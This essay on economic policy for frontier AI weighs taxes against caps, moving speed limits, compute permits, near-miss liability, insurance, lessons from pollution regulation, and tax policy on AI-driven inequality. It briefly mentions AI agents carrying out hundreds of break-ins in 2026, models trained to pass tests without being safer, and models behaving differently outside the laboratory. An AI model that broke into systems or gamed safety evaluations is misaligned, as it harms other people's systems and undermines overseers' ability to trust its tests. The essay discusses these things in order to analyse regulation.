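Suppose a government wants to control how many times a year a company doubles the computing power behind its models. It thinks extra speed is worth $12 billion per doubling at first, and $1 billion less for each doubling the company already makes. The harm from extra speed starts at zero and rises by $3 billion with each doubling. The best pace is three doublings a year, where the gain and harm from extra speed are both $9 billion per doubling. The government can cap the pace at three or charge $9 billion per doubling.

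If each doubling is really worth $4 billion more than the government thought, the best pace is four doublings. The cap holds the company to three, which costs society $2 billion. Under the tax, the company speeds up to seven, which costs society $18 billion. The mistake costs nine times as much under the tax because harm rises three times as steeply as the gain falls, and the ratio of the costs is the square of that number. If the gain fell three times as steeply as harm rose, the mistake would cost nine times as much under the cap.

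If AI becomes much more dangerous past some threshold, as in Fudenberg and Koh's model of two racing firms, Weitzman's rule clearly favours a cap near that threshold. Well below it, where another doubling does little extra harm, a tax would be better.

But Weitzman's rule is about mistakes over what companies gain, and governments know even less about the harm. Suppose a regulator believes the danger begins at five doublings when it really begins at three. A cap of five is then as dangerous as a tax that leads the company to choose five. The regulator can use the rule to help choose between a cap and a tax, but not to find the threshold.

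### A limit that moves

Since nobody knows where the danger begins, a regulator may want to change the cap as evidence comes in. Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026), in *Technology Speed Limits*, ask how to do this when the regulator knows neither how a company learns about the danger nor exactly how much risk it is willing to take. A company can learn by waiting or by scaling the technology up, which is irreversible. It is willing to take more risk than the public because it doesn't bear all the harm or because it gets an outsized share of the gains.

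Koh and Sanguanmoo propose that the regulator work out how far it would scale up the technology at each date if it were in charge, and make that the limit. For example, it might allow a company to reach ten times its current scale this year and thirty times next year, but hold it at ten if worrying evidence appears. The company can go more slowly without penalty. They prove that no tax or other rule gives a better guarantee in the worst case. Whatever the company knows or wants, the public can expect to do at least as well as if the regulator ran the technology itself.

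This works because when a company that is more willing to take risks than the public stays below the limit, it has probably learned something worrying or has good reason to wait for more information. In either case, the public would want it to hold back too.

A tax on every step could interfere with this, because the company might slow down just to save money. *Robust Technology Regulation* (2024), an earlier paper by the same two economists, recommends a fixed fee for starting risky research and a hard limit on how far it can go. Within the limit, further experiments are not taxed, so the company stops only when the results give it a reason to.

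The regulator also never has reason to abandon the moving limit later. Koh and Sanguanmoo show that no other rule with the same guarantee has this property. This matters because companies will take a limit less seriously if they expect the government to abandon it.

Although this guarantee holds for even the worst kind of company, it is only as good as the regulator's understanding of the danger. If the regulator would have caused a disaster by mistake in the company's place, the limit will let the company cause it. The regulator also has to measure a company's scale reliably. Koh and Sanguanmoo leave open where the limits should be, who should decide and how to enforce them. In early June 2026, the month before OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in, they thought the world might still be some distance from needing any such policy.

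### Permits for computing

Governments can also let companies trade their shares of a cap, as the United States did with sulphur dioxide emissions. *AI Cap-and-Trade* (Bornstein and Bedi, 2026) proposes such a scheme for the electricity that companies use to run models for customers. The proposal leaves out training because Bornstein and Bedi think capping it would damage research.

Each year, a public body would give each large company a free allowance equal to the company's own volume of computation multiplied by a benchmark for how much power each calculation should need. A company that needed 20% less power than the benchmark could sell the spare fifth of its allowance to a less efficient company or save it for later. Bornstein and Bedi want the scheme to reduce emissions and help smaller companies and academics compete, and they don't offer it as protection against catastrophe.

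The scheme would also provide little protection as a side effect. A company could still train a model of any size, and if it became more efficient, it could run more copies on the same power. Bornstein and Bedi prove that companies would use less computation under their scheme, but only when each company's allowance is fixed. Under the formula they propose, a company that runs more computation gets a larger allowance. A company that exactly matched the benchmark would receive all the extra permits it needed, so it would have little reason to cut back.

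A government could design a similar permit scheme for AI training, but trading would be a poor fit. Trading works best when it doesn't matter who pollutes. One large training run could be far more dangerous than ten small ones that use the same total computing power, and the company most eager to race might buy everyone else's permits. The government would therefore need to set a separate limit for each company, which would remove much of the point of trading.

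Bornstein and Bedi also mention a refundable deposit, which is more closely tied to safety. A company would pay the deposit and get it back with interest if its model caused no safety problems within a set period. The government would already hold the money if something went wrong. But the deposit could not cover a global catastrophe, and the company would already have it back if harm appeared after the period ended.

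### Suing over near misses

Courts can establish who caused damage and how much it cost once it has occurred, without having to estimate the danger before a company acts. Gans finds that liability often does better than bans, because companies that expect to pay will take account of harm that nobody has yet proved. But limited liability weakens this incentive when the possible damage is very large.

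The legal scholar Gabriel Weil has proposed addressing this through liability for smaller accidents. If an AI system does modest damage in a way that could easily have been catastrophic, courts would add punitive damages for the larger risk the developer took. The developer would then pay for the danger of a catastrophe while it still had money and courts still functioned.

In the earlier example, a $5 trillion cyberattack left victims $4.2 trillion short because the developer was worth only $800 billion. If a model has a 1 in 1,000 chance of enabling such an attack, the expected uncompensated damage is $4.2 billion. Suppose the same weakness has a 1 in 20 chance of causing a minor accident. Punitive damages of $84 billion for that accident would add $4.2 billion to the developer's expected losses from releasing the model, so it would have to take the whole risk into account.

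This only works if near misses are much more common than catastrophes. With a 1 in 200 chance of a minor accident, the court would have to award $840 billion, which is more than the company is worth. A jury would also have to estimate the chance of a catastrophe that didn't happen. It would have evidence from the accident, unlike a regulator setting a tax in advance, but its estimate could still be wildly wrong.

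The Hugging Face break-in is an obvious candidate for such a case, since the theft was minor but a more capable or more hostile model might have done enormous damage in the same way. It also shows the proposal's most awkward side effect: a company that might owe $84 billion for a minor accident has a strong reason to hide it, and other developers then couldn't learn from what went wrong. Weil's proposal would work much better alongside outside evaluators who could report accidents themselves.

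### What insurers can do

Insurance turns uncertain future damages into a regular bill. Suppose an AI company worth $1 billion has a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of causing $20 billion in damage, and a precaution that costs $5 million a year would halve that risk. The company can't lose more than $1 billion, so the precaution is worth only $500,000 a year to it. If the law makes the company insure against the full damage, a fair premium is $20 million a year. The precaution would cut the premium to $10 million, so the company would take the precaution.

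But if the insurer can't tell whether the company has taken the precaution, the premium stays at $20 million. The company then has even less reason to be careful than it would without insurance, since the insurer would pay for an accident. Economists call this moral hazard. In that case, insurance spreads the cost of accidents without preventing any, and may cause more.

Insurers can reduce risk by inspecting companies, requiring safety standards, charging careless customers more and paying for safety research. Car insurers, for instance, fund an institute that rates how well cars protect people in a crash. But insurers can also undercut each other's prices to win customers, accept safety checks that are only a formality, or help companies hide information from the courts. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, by Cristian Trout of the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, examines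 which of these effects is stronger.

Trout expects insurers to help least with accidents that hurt a company's own customers, since the threat of lost sales already discourages those, and most with rare, very large accidents that hurt other people. A company may be too confident or too hurried to guard against these rare accidents, while an insurer with its own money at stake has reason to be more cautious. This partly answers the problem Guerreiro and colleagues raise, because an optimistic developer would have to pay a premium based on the insurer's estimate of the risk instead of its own.

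Those rare, very large accidents are also the ones that insurers avoid. Trout finds that existing policies probably cover most of the AI accidents seen so far, such as errors and copyright violations, although few mention AI explicitly. These policies almost always exclude warlike acts, nuclear or radiological harm and failures of critical infrastructure, and they cap the payout for each incident. Insurers are also adding exclusions for AI as losses grow. Guerreiro and colleagues attribute this retreat to uncertainty and disagreement about the danger.

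Trout estimates that the largest companies can put together at most about $20 billion of insurance cover. That is a huge sum for a small developer, but Google or Microsoft could pay it without going bankrupt. It is only 0.4% of the damage in the $5 trillion example. All American property and casualty insurers together have about $1.1 trillion to spare for claims. Insurance also deals with accidents, so it would do little about people who deliberately misuse a model.

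Trout therefore wants the law to require insurance for catastrophic accidents, preferably from one specialised insurer that the main developers own together. A developer could not meet the requirement by setting up its own insurer. A shared insurer could fund safety research that helps every developer, and each developer would have reason to care about the others' mistakes because it would help pay for them. Trout works for a company that insures AI risks, so some suspicion is reasonable, but a single insurer owned by the developers would not obviously bring that company more business.

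No private insurer could cover the largest disasters. Trout has suggested elsewhere that the government insure those itself, charge developers according to their risk, and put the money towards safety. Trout acknowledges that such a premium would in effect be a Pigouvian tax. To set it, the government would have to estimate the odds of a catastrophe without a private insurer's price to check its estimate against.

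## What does pollution control teach, and where does the comparison fail?

Governments have rarely known how much harm a pollutant did when they began to regulate it, but have sometimes done well anyway. American rules on car exhaust, leaded petrol and sulphur dioxide, and an international treaty on chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, all cut pollution a great deal while people went on driving, using electricity and running refrigerators. The big failure is carbon dioxide, which AI resembles in some ways, though in others it is more like the pollutants that governments regulated successfully.

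### Limits that no car could meet

In 1961 carmakers voluntarily fitted cars sold in California with a device that stopped some fumes escaping from the engine. *Linking Induced Technological Change, Competitiveness and Environmental Regulation* (Lee, Veloso and Hounshell, 2007) reports that they did little to develop anything better. When California set limits for 1966, carmakers met them by adjusting their engines. Independent firms that had developed add-ons to clean the exhaust left the business once the carmakers announced these adjustments, according to a course timeline from MIT OpenCourseWare. A rule that an industry can meet with existing technology gives firms little reason to invent something better.

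Customers weren't going to solve the problem either. According to Johnson's *Regulating and Re-regulating the Automobile*, Phil Myers, the president of the automotive engineers' society, wrote in 1970 that individual buyers would not choose to pay more for a cleaner car. Myers concluded that the government had to act.

The Clean Air Act of 1970 told carmakers to cut hydrocarbons and carbon monoxide from new cars by 90% by 1975, and nitrogen oxides by 90% by 1976. No existing technology could do this. Gerard and Lave (2007), in *Experiments in technology forcing*, use the term *technology forcing* for setting a standard that companies cannot yet meet. The limits were in grams per mile, and carmakers could meet them however they liked.

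Carmakers fought the limits. The law allowed the head of the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) to suspend the limits for a year if the industry couldn't comply, so the agency had to find out what was possible. Vinsel explains in *Establishing the State of the Art* that this was difficult because information was scarce. Since 1969, a legal settlement had forbidden the companies to share research on emissions controls. The EPA held hearings and made its own technical assessments between 1972 and 1975.

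The hydrocarbon limit took effect in 1980 and the other two in 1981, five or six years late. Congress had also relaxed the limit on nitrogen oxides from 0.4 to 1 gram per mile.

The law still worked. Carmakers began fitting catalytic converters in 1975 to meet interim limits, and more advanced ones followed. Lee and colleagues studied patents on emissions controls and found that the standards led companies to invent more. American companies also became more inventive relative to foreign rivals. Patents are an imperfect measure, since companies patent many inventions they never use, but these ended up in ordinary cars.

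However, the limits capped pollution per mile, and Americans drove 178% more miles in 2005 than in 1970, according to the EPA's *Cars, Trucks, Buses, and "Nonroad" Equipment*. If every car had polluted 90% less per mile, total pollution would have fallen by only 72%. A safety standard for individual AI models would have the same weakness. If each AI agent became ten times less likely to cause an accident, but companies ran a hundred times as many agents, there would be ten times as many accidents.

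### Trading lead

Refiners began adding lead to petrol in the 1920s because it was a cheap way to improve engine performance. Lead poisoning had been a familiar disease of workers since Roman times, as *Ethyl lead gas history* points out, but the evidence about exhaust fumes came late. Newell and Rogers (2003) report in *The Market-based Lead Phasedown* that by 1979 studies increasingly linked lead in the air to lower IQ in children and higher blood pressure in adults. Nielsen is therefore only partly right to list leaded petrol among the inventions whose harms people understood too late.

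The American phase-out of leaded petrol began mainly because lead ruins catalytic converters. In 1974 the EPA introduced rules requiring unleaded petrol for the new cars that had them. It also planned to limit the average lead content of all petrol from 1975, but postponed this until 1979. Oil companies had testified that the limits would make petrol unaffordable and leave them unable to pay for exploration, according to the campaign group Environmental Defense Fund (2011).

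In 1981 the Reagan administration considered relaxing the lead limits, as small refiners and the makers of lead additives wanted. But several large refiners had already invested in equipment to remove lead, and realised that strict rules would give them an advantage over smaller competitors. Loeb's *Leading the Charge* describes how many refiners who had opposed lead limits since the 1920s now opposed deregulation. New evidence of harm to health also appeared, and in 1982 the government tightened the rules instead. The large refiners had selfish motives for supporting a good policy, and the same may be true of AI companies that ask for regulation.

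The 1982 rules allowed an average of 1.1 grams of lead per gallon of leaded petrol and let refiners trade allowances. Suppose a large refinery made 100 million gallons at 0.9 grams per gallon. It would be 20 million grams under the limit and could sell that unused allowance to a small refinery making 50 million gallons at 1.5 grams per gallon. At one cent a gram, the small refinery would pay $200,000 and could put off buying expensive equipment. The total amount of lead would be the same as if both had exactly met the limit.

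The EPA cut the limit on lead in gasoline to 0.5 grams per gallon in 1985 and 0.1 in 1986, and let refiners who cut lead early save their unused permits for later. It expected the 0.1-gram limit to cost $608 million in 1986 and bring benefits of nearly $7 billion, mostly from lower blood pressure. Newell and Rogers conclude that trading and saving permits cut the cost by hundreds of millions of dollars compared with a uniform limit.

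Lead use in petrol would have declined anyway as people scrapped their old cars, but the limits on refineries account for about 36% of the reduction between 1979 and 1988, or more than half a million tons. The United States banned lead in petrol in 1996, 22 years after the first rules.

The trading scheme had a loophole. Because the limit was an average per gallon, a service station could add alcohol to leaded petrol and sell permits for the lead it had "saved". If it added 100,000 gallons of alcohol to a million gallons that exactly met the 1.1-gram limit, it earned permits for 110,000 grams without removing any lead. The practice had some justification, since alcohol can replace some of the lead that refiners would otherwise use. But the EPA had expected reports from about 250 refineries, and by early 1986 about 600 alcohol blenders were also sending reports, many of them full of mistakes.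 Some sellers of invalid permits might have disappeared before anyone caught them.

### Cutting sulphur by half

Acid rain was largely a side effect of earlier regulation. In the 1970s the government limited the concentration of sulphur dioxide in the air in any one place. Electricity companies responded by building more than 400 tall chimneys, which carried the gas away from nearby towns and let it fall as acid rain far downwind. Schmalensee and Stavins (2012) describe this history and the government's next attempt in *The SO2 Allowance Trading System*.

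By the late 1980s, many people were concerned that acid rain was damaging forests and lakes, but the electricity industry objected to the cost of stopping it. Edward Addison, who ran the Southern Company, told Congress in 1989 that the acid rain bill could cost customers $5.5 billion a year until 2000 and $7.1 billion in each year of the following decade, according to the Center for American Progress's *Groundhog Days* (2014). In *Acid Rain*, J. Laurence Kulp, a former research director of the federal acid rain programme, also criticised what he called a "crash effort".

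In 1990 Congress passed a law to limit sulfur dioxide emissions from power plants. It covered the 263 dirtiest generating units from 1995, and about 3,200 units from 2000, with a national cap of 8.95 million tons a year, half the 1980 level. The government gave plants free permits, which they could trade or save. Monitors measured emissions continuously, and plants paid a fine of $2,000 for every ton they emitted without a permit, though nearly all complied.

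Sulphur emissions from power plants fell by 36% between 1990 and 2004, while electricity generation from coal rose by 25%. Plants therefore emitted about half as much sulphur per unit of coal power. Emissions reached the target in 2007 and had fallen to 5.1 million tons by 2010.

The programme cost between $0.5 billion and $2 billion a year, far less than Addison had predicted. Some of this was luck. Earlier deregulation of the railways had made it much cheaper to bring low-sulphur coal from Wyoming and Montana to power plants in the east. Equipment for removing sulphur from smoke also worked better than expected, taking out about 95% of it instead of 80% to 85%, as Harrington, Morgenstern and Nelson (1999) found in *On the Accuracy of Regulatory Cost Estimates*.

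Early estimates in some studies had the benefits roughly equal to the costs, but later estimates of the benefits were $59 billion to $116 billion a year. More than 95% of that came from people breathing cleaner air, because sulphur dioxide forms tiny particles that damage health. The law was passed to protect lakes and forests, but they recovered much more slowly than people had hoped.

Trading also had a hidden drawback, because the permits treated every ton of sulphur dioxide alike, although a ton does more harm where more people breathe it. Plants in the west sold permits to plants in the more crowded east. *Retrospective Analysis of U.S. Federal Environmental Regulation* (Morgenstern, 2018) summarises a study which found that this increased the damage to health in 2002 by several billion dollars compared with no trading. The permit market later collapsed after court decisions and new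 regulations.

### The ozone treaty

In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that CFCs, chemicals common in refrigerators and spray cans, could destroy the ozone that protects people from ultraviolet light. Chemical companies resisted limits for years. British scientists reported a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica in 1985, and governments signed the Montreal Protocol in September 1987, before researchers had firmly established that CFCs caused the hole. Later amendments sped up the phase-out, and rich countries had largely stopped making CFCs by 1996.

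New chemicals made the CFC phase-out much easier. In 1986 nobody could produce HFC-134a commercially, but from 1991 most new American cars used it instead of a CFC in their air conditioning. Harrington and colleagues mention that Du Pont, a leading CFC producer, owned patents on several promising substitutes and may have seen the phase-out as a chance to win customers from its rivals. As with the large oil refiners, a company that had invested in the alternative had less reason to fight the rule.

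A 1986 report by the research organisation RAND overestimated the cost of restricting CFCs. The EPA's 1988 estimates were lower, and some were too low, partly because governments brought the deadlines forward before cheaper alternatives were ready.

### How wrong were the forecasts?

People who support regulation often cite these stories to show that industry exaggerates the cost of new rules. The most popular comparison overstates the gap between forecast and price. Some in the industry predicted that cutting sulphur dioxide would cost up to $1,500 a ton, and permits later sold for about $150. Harrington and colleagues cite a fairer comparison, between a forecast of $250 and a price of about $125. The forecast of the programme's total cost in its first few years was about right.

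Harrington and colleagues also compared regulators' forecasts with later estimates for 25 environmental and workplace safety rules, 18 of them from the US federal government. They counted a forecast as accurate if the later estimate came within about 25% of it.

| What regulators forecast | Too high | Accurate | Too low | Unclear |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 12 | 5 | 2 | 6 |
| Cost per unit of pollution removed | 12 | 7 | 6 | 0 |
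| Amount of pollution removed | 9 | 10 | 4 | 2 |

Regulators overestimated total costs much more often than they underestimated them. But some rules cost less than expected because they achieved less than planned. Coke producers spent far less than forecast on a 1975 workplace rule, largely because many of them didn't fully comply. The EPA's forecasts of cost per unit were too low about as often as they were too high. Forecasts were most often too high for rules that used trading or charges, which let companies find cheaper methods that regulators hadn't thought of. But such rules make up eight of the 25 rules studied, far more than their share of all regulation. Harrington and colleagues also worry that they may have accidentally picked rules whose costs were especially likely to be overestimated.

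Later research supports the same conclusion, but less strongly. Morgenstern reports a slight tendency to overestimate both costs and benefits across 34 comparisons. *A Review of Retrospective Cost Analyses* (Fraas, Kopits and Wolverton, 2023) covered 28 studies of EPA rules and found that forecasts most often went wrong because regulators misjudged what would have happened without the rule or allowed too little for innovation.

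Delaying a rule can also make an industry's cost forecast look less accurate than it was. An industry may predict ruinous costs, get the rule postponed for a few years and use the time to find a cheaper method. Its forecast then looks far too high, though it might have been close to correct if the rule had taken effect immediately.

These studies also count only what companies spend on complying. Harrington and colleagues cite models in which the long-run cost of regulation is 30% to 50% higher than compliance spending, because higher prices in one industry affect the rest of the economy. Most importantly for AI, the studies leave out the value of inventions that companies never made because they were busy complying, which is very hard to measure. That value is probably small when a factory has to install a filter, but if a government slows AI research, delayed inventions are most of the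 cost. The record is therefore a reason to doubt AI companies that say safeguards or outside testing would be ruinously expensive, but it is very weak evidence about the cost of a slowdown.

### Why carbon was harder

Since the 1992 United Nations climate treaty, nearly every government has accepted that carbon dioxide does harm, yet most of the world's emissions still have no direct price. The European Union adopted a trading system in 2003, partly inspired by the American one for sulphur. The United States has never had a national carbon price, and conservative politicians there turned against carbon trading even though Republican administrations had championed the same method for sulphur.

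Carbon emissions are hard to control partly because the harm spreads over the whole world. Suppose cutting a ton of carbon costs a country $50 and prevents $100 of damage, but only $10 of that damage would have happened at home. The world gains $50 from the cut, but the country loses $40. CFCs also did worldwide harm, but manufacturers could replace them fairly cheaply. Replacing coal, oil and gas throughout the economy is harder.

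Frontier AI is like CFCs in that a few companies make it, so a government knows whom to regulate. But it is like fossil fuels in that businesses everywhere want to use it, much of the potential harm would fall on other countries, and there is no obvious substitute. International rivalry makes regulation even harder.

In *Lessons from the Clean Air Act*, Carlson and Burtraw argue that climate policy has to survive for decades after the politicians who passed it leave office, and has to change as people learn more. They point to the United States' retreat from its climate efforts as a warning. AI policy would need to adapt much faster, but making a law easier to revise also makes it easier to weaken.

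### Restricting waste and restricting the product

Car use and coal power kept growing under strict rules, so regulation doesn't have to ruin an industry. But exhaust and sulphur were waste products that no customer wanted. Some AI rules are similar, such as requirements to protect models from theft or to block requests for help with cyberattacks. Pacing AI development is different because it limits how capable the models become. It is more like limiting how much electricity power companies produce than requiring them to clean their smoke.

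A supporter of pacing could reply that customers can keep buying existing models and that spending on AI would still grow. This seems right, but sulphur trading isn't evidence for it.

Pollution control offers useful evidence that regulation encourages invention. *Regulation as the Mother of Innovation* (Taylor, Rubin and Hounshell, 2005) found that regulation did more than public research money to bring about inventions for controlling sulphur dioxide. Even the expectation of regulation helped. If AI companies expected a law to require better safeguards soon, they might start working on them before it passed.

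But the technology regulators expect sometimes arrives late or isn't widely adopted. In 1978 American regulators limited workers' exposure to lead and expected companies to adopt cleaner smelting processes. The only American smelter using one of these processes went bankrupt in the mid-1980s. Companies mostly relied on respirators and better hygiene, and in 1994 exposure was still above the limit. A rule requiring fuel suppliers to use more biofuel also depended on technology that developed late. In 2013 the price of biofuel credits, an upper limit on the rule's effect on fuel prices, was as much as 1,400% above the EPA's estimate of the cost.

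AI developers might respond to a strict alignment rule as the lead companies did. If developers couldn't make a model share their goals, they could add filters that caught most of its bad behaviour. The filters would be worth adding, but the model still wouldn't share the developers' goals.

When carmakers couldn't meet the original emissions deadlines, the government extended them and let the companies keep selling cars. Lawmakers would face similar pressure to extend a safety deadline if an AI company missed it, especially now that so much of the stock market depends on AI.

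### What a regulator can measure

Machines can measure the carbon monoxide in a car's exhaust, so a limit of 3.4 grams per mile gave engineers a clear target. Nobody can yet write an equivalent limit for catastrophic AI risk, because no machine measures the chance that an AI model will help someone start a pandemic, or that it will behave differently outside the laboratory.

Regulators didn't measure the harm from pollution very well either. The EPA checked how much lead refiners used, and didn't have to work out how much each refinery lowered children's IQs. In 1990, nobody had a credible estimate of the benefits of different sulphur caps. Politicians chose the cap mainly by looking for the point where further cuts would become much more expensive, and they wanted cuts large enough to satisfy environmentalists and keep a campaign promise the president had made. The cap turned out to be an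 excellent policy. A government could likewise limit the computing power that companies use for training, or test models for particular dangerous skills, without knowing the exact odds of a disaster.

This is a good answer to people who say that governments can't regulate AI until they can measure the risk, but it doesn't solve the measurement problem. A gram of lead is as poisonous this year as last year, whereas better methods let developers build a more capable model with the same computing power. Companies might also train models to pass a particular test without making them safer in general, much as electricity companies cleaned the air around their plants by building taller chimneys. Regulators would have to keep changing what they measured.

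### Time to correct mistakes

The car limits came years late, and the early limits on lead were too weak. These mistakes did harm, but governments could correct them by tightening the rules. An AI disaster could happen all at once and leave much less chance for correction. The timescales also differ. Even the highly successful ozone treaty took about nine years to end most production of CFCs in rich countries, while Amodei's warning about badly aligned agents concerns the next 6 to 12 months.

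Some pollution, however, has to be regulated before its worst effects appear. CFCs stay in the atmosphere for decades, so by the time the worst damage occurred, it would have been too late to prevent. Governments acted early partly for that reason. The possibility of a sudden AI disaster is also a reason to regulate sooner and more strictly. But governments would have to get the important limits roughly right the first time, and with pollution they usually needed several attempts.

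### Acting before the damage shows

Governments usually acted on pollution only after people could see the damage or doctors could measure it. With leaded petrol, that took about fifty years. Catastrophic AI risk may be especially hard to demonstrate beforehand. *How to be a wise optimist about science and technology?* (Nielsen, 2024) gives several reasons. If people can already describe a route to disaster in detail, it doesn't take a superhuman AI to find it. A convincing warning would probably lead people to prevent the disaster. And anyone who knows a detailed way to cause a disaster has good reason not to publish it.

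The ozone treaty is the best example of early pollution control, because governments agreed to it before CFCs had visibly hurt many people. But Molina and Rowland had described a specific chemical reaction that other scientists could check. Researchers who fear a much more capable AI can't offer anything so precise.

Supporters of AI regulation can point to smaller accidents, such as the hundreds of break-ins by AI agents in 2026. This visible harm may build support for regulation, as the ozone hole did for the ozone treaty. The break-ins are good evidence about cyberattacks but much weaker evidence about engineered viruses. Still, the sulphur law did most of its good by preventing a harm that hardly anyone had in mind when it passed. A law aimed at the break-ins might also reduce other dangers, since companies would have to control their agents better.

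### Taking out the danger

In all four successes, companies could remove the harmful part and keep the useful one. Drivers didn't care whether their petrol contained lead, and refrigerators ran just as well on a different chemical. Carbon dioxide has been harder to control partly because burning coal for energy always produces it.

Nielsen thinks AI's benefits are hard to separate from its dangers, because the knowledge that helps a biologist design a treatment can also help someone design a weapon. He quotes the mathematician John von Neumann, who wrote of technology in 1955 that "it is never possible to separate the lions from the lambs". If so, a powerful biology model has no equivalent of unleaded petrol, which removed the lead but still powered cars.

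This is the most serious problem with the comparison, but it doesn't apply equally to every danger. Breaking into other companies' computers doesn't make a coding agent more useful to its customers. Developers can also restrict the most dangerous biological abilities to a few trusted laboratories while selling other abilities widely. The problem is greatest for models that anyone can download and retrain.

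Society can also protect itself from a technology without changing it. Matches still start fires, but Nielsen points out that by 2014 the United States was spending more than $300 billion a year on fire safety, including better building materials and ways to detect fires. Governments could similarly spend far more on securing software and detecting new diseases. Nielsen worries that such defences depend on institutions, which change slowly, while AI may uncover new threats quickly. Pacing could therefore help even if it made no individual model safer, because it would give people more time to build defences.

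## Can AI's effect on inequality be corrected afterwards?

People who want governments to steer commercial AI can also cite how governments already reduce inequality. Market economies let some people earn far more than others, and governments then narrow the gap with taxes, benefits and labour law. If the same approach works for AI, companies can build whatever is most productive and governments can redistribute the gains later. If it doesn't, governments may have to influence what companies build, or how fast employers adopt it, before workers lose their incomes.

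### Produce first, share later

Suppose an insurer can pay people $110 to check a batch of claims, or have an AI system do it for $100. A 20% tax on computing raises the price of the AI to $120, so the insurer keeps using people. The government collects nothing, and the work costs $10 more than it would without the tax. A tax on profits would let the insurer switch to AI and then take part of the $10 it saved, which the government could give to the people who lost the work.

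In 1971, the economists Peter Diamond and James Mirrlees worked out the general principle that governments should leave production alone and redistribute the output. *Steering Technological Progress*, by Korinek and Stiglitz (2021), starts from the same point, that a planner who can move money freely between people should pick the technology that produces the most and then divide the output. *The Economic Benefits and Costs of AI* (2026) applies this to AI that raises some wages and cuts others. Workers whom AI can replace become poorer in absolute terms, but total output grows, so a tax on the workers who gain could leave everyone better off. The paper assumes that people work just as much however heavily the government taxes them, which makes redistribution look easier than it is.

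The $10 saving to society in the insurance example also assumes that the people who used to check claims find other work worth about $110. If they stay unemployed, the insurer still saves money, but society loses what they would have produced.

### The case against a compute tax

A compute tax is a levy on processing power, for example on chips, data centres or hours of computing. Albrecht (2026), in *A compute tax is a REALLY dumb idea*, argues that it fails nearly every standard test in public finance. The tax raises costs in every field that uses computing, including drug discovery, weather forecasting and fraud detection. It also discourages investment in data centres, and Albrecht expects workers to bear much of that loss through lower wages. This follows if computers make workers more productive, but workers whom computers replace, such as claims checkers, would probably earn more if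 there were fewer computers.

Albrecht's practical objections are harder to answer. A legislature would have to decide whether the tax covers a chip that renders a video game or a phone that corrects spelling. Companies could relabel their computing to avoid a narrow definition, while a broad one would tax everything with a processor. Companies could also move training runs to Canada or the Gulf. ITIF, a technology think tank, also argues in *Taxing AI Compute Would Be a Mistake* (2026) that investment could go abroad, and adds that small firms would find the extra cost hardest to bear.

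For now, a compute tax couldn't raise enough to pay for a basic income. At their third-quarter rate, Anthropic and OpenAI together take in about $108 billion a year. A 10% tax on this revenue would raise about $11 billion, or roughly $32 a year for each American. A government that wanted much more would need a very high rate, and the waste from a tax grows with the square of its rate. Raising the same sum from a tax base one-tenth the size takes ten times the rate and, if both bases respond to tax in the same way, wastes about ten times as much. AI revenue is growing so fast, however, that this objection may not last.

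Albrecht does want one change, which is to remove the tax code's bias towards automation before adding a new tax on machines. American employers pay a payroll tax of 7.65% of wages, most of it only up to a cap, and no similar tax on software. A worker with a salary of $100,000 therefore costs $107,650, so an employer saves money by using an AI system that does the same job for $105,000, even though the system costs more before tax. MIT Stone Center's *How the US tax code incentivizes companies to replace workers with AI* (2026) puts the overall effective tax rate at 25.5% on labour and 5% on software and equipment. Albrecht's change fits the principle of leaving production alone, so supporters and opponents of a compute tax could both accept it. Michel is an exception, and denies in *The AI Panic Is Producing Terrible Tax Ideas* that the tax code favours capital at all.

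### When the tax base shrinks

Correcting incomes afterwards requires tax revenue, which most governments get from the workers AI might replace. Taxes on labour supply about two-thirds of American federal revenue, according to RAND's *If AI Takes the Jobs, Who Will Pay the Taxes?*. In RAND's simulation of a 10% fall in employment, where displaced workers find no new jobs, labour tax revenue falls by 1.5% of GDP. If a few AI companies can charge monopoly prices, business tax revenue rises by 0.2% of GDP, which offsets little of the loss. If competition makes AI cheap, customers benefit, but corporate tax receipts also fall, leaving the government with even less to redistribute.

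Higher tax rates on wages can't solve this. Korinek and Lockwood (2026), in *Public Finance in the Age of AI*, derive the most a government can raise from them, as a share of the economy:

maximum revenue = s/(1 + εs)

Here s is labour's share of national income and ε is how strongly people cut their hours when take-home pay falls. Suppose ε is 0.5, meaning that a 1% drop in take-home pay leads people to work 0.5% less. If labour's share is 60%, the government can raise at most 46% of national income. If the share falls to 10%, it can raise at most 9.5%, even with a tax rate of 95%.

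Korinek and Lockwood would therefore move towards taxing consumption. A 25% tax on spending is equivalent to a 20% tax on wages and on the wealth people already have, so it reaches shareholders who live off their savings. They would also tax *rents*, meaning returns above what an investor needed in order to invest. If investors would have built a data centre for an 8% return and it earns 30%, a government can tax the other 22 percentage points without losing the data centre. But the 30% may have been a reward for taking a risk, and tax officials can't easily tell. In a more distant case, where AI systems own most capital and spend it on their own ends, people's spending would be too small a tax base. Korinek and Lockwood would then tax the systems' capital directly, at about 4% a year in their simplest model.

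Governments can tax company profits as income shifts from wages to shareholders, but higher profits don't always bring in more tax. *How the AI boom could worsen the rich world's fiscal crunch*, an analysis by The Economist in Hindustan Times, reports that American profits grew by 30% in a year while taxes on them fell sharply, partly because new rules let firms deduct more of their investment. It estimates that a ten-point fall in labour's share of income could more than double Italy's budget deficit as a share of GDP, while Australia and South Korea, which tax capital more heavily, would fare fairly well. The problem is therefore largely one of tax design, and governments can fix it if they are willing to.

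### Steering when transfers leak

Redistribution also wastes some of the money it moves, because people avoid taxes, work less or spend time on paperwork. Korinek and Stiglitz find that when transfers are impossible or costly, a planner can be right to choose a less productive technology that leads to higher pay for workers.

Suppose one AI system replaces clerks and earns $100 for its owners and $20 for workers. Another assists clerks and earns $70 for its owners and $40 for workers. The first produces $10 more in total. If transfers cost nothing, the government should allow the first system and move $20 from the owners to the workers, which leaves the owners with $80 and the workers with $40. But if half of the money is lost in the transfer, the government has to take $40 from the owners to deliver $20, which leaves the owners with only $60. The second system is then better, because the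 owners get $70 and the workers still get $40. In this example, steering development toward the second system is better than redistributing afterwards whenever more than a third of the money taken from the owners is lost.

A government could steer development by taxing the first system or subsidising the second. Korinek and Stiglitz also suggest lower taxes on labour and public funding for research that helps workers. Their favourite example of a helpful technology is the navigation system, which lets people without much training work as drivers, while a self-driving car replaces them. But navigation systems also make experienced drivers' knowledge of the streets less valuable. The effect on workers depends on demand as well. If people don't buy much more tax advice when it becomes cheaper, a tool that doubles an adviser's output will probably halve the number of advisers, even if it helps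 each one do the job.

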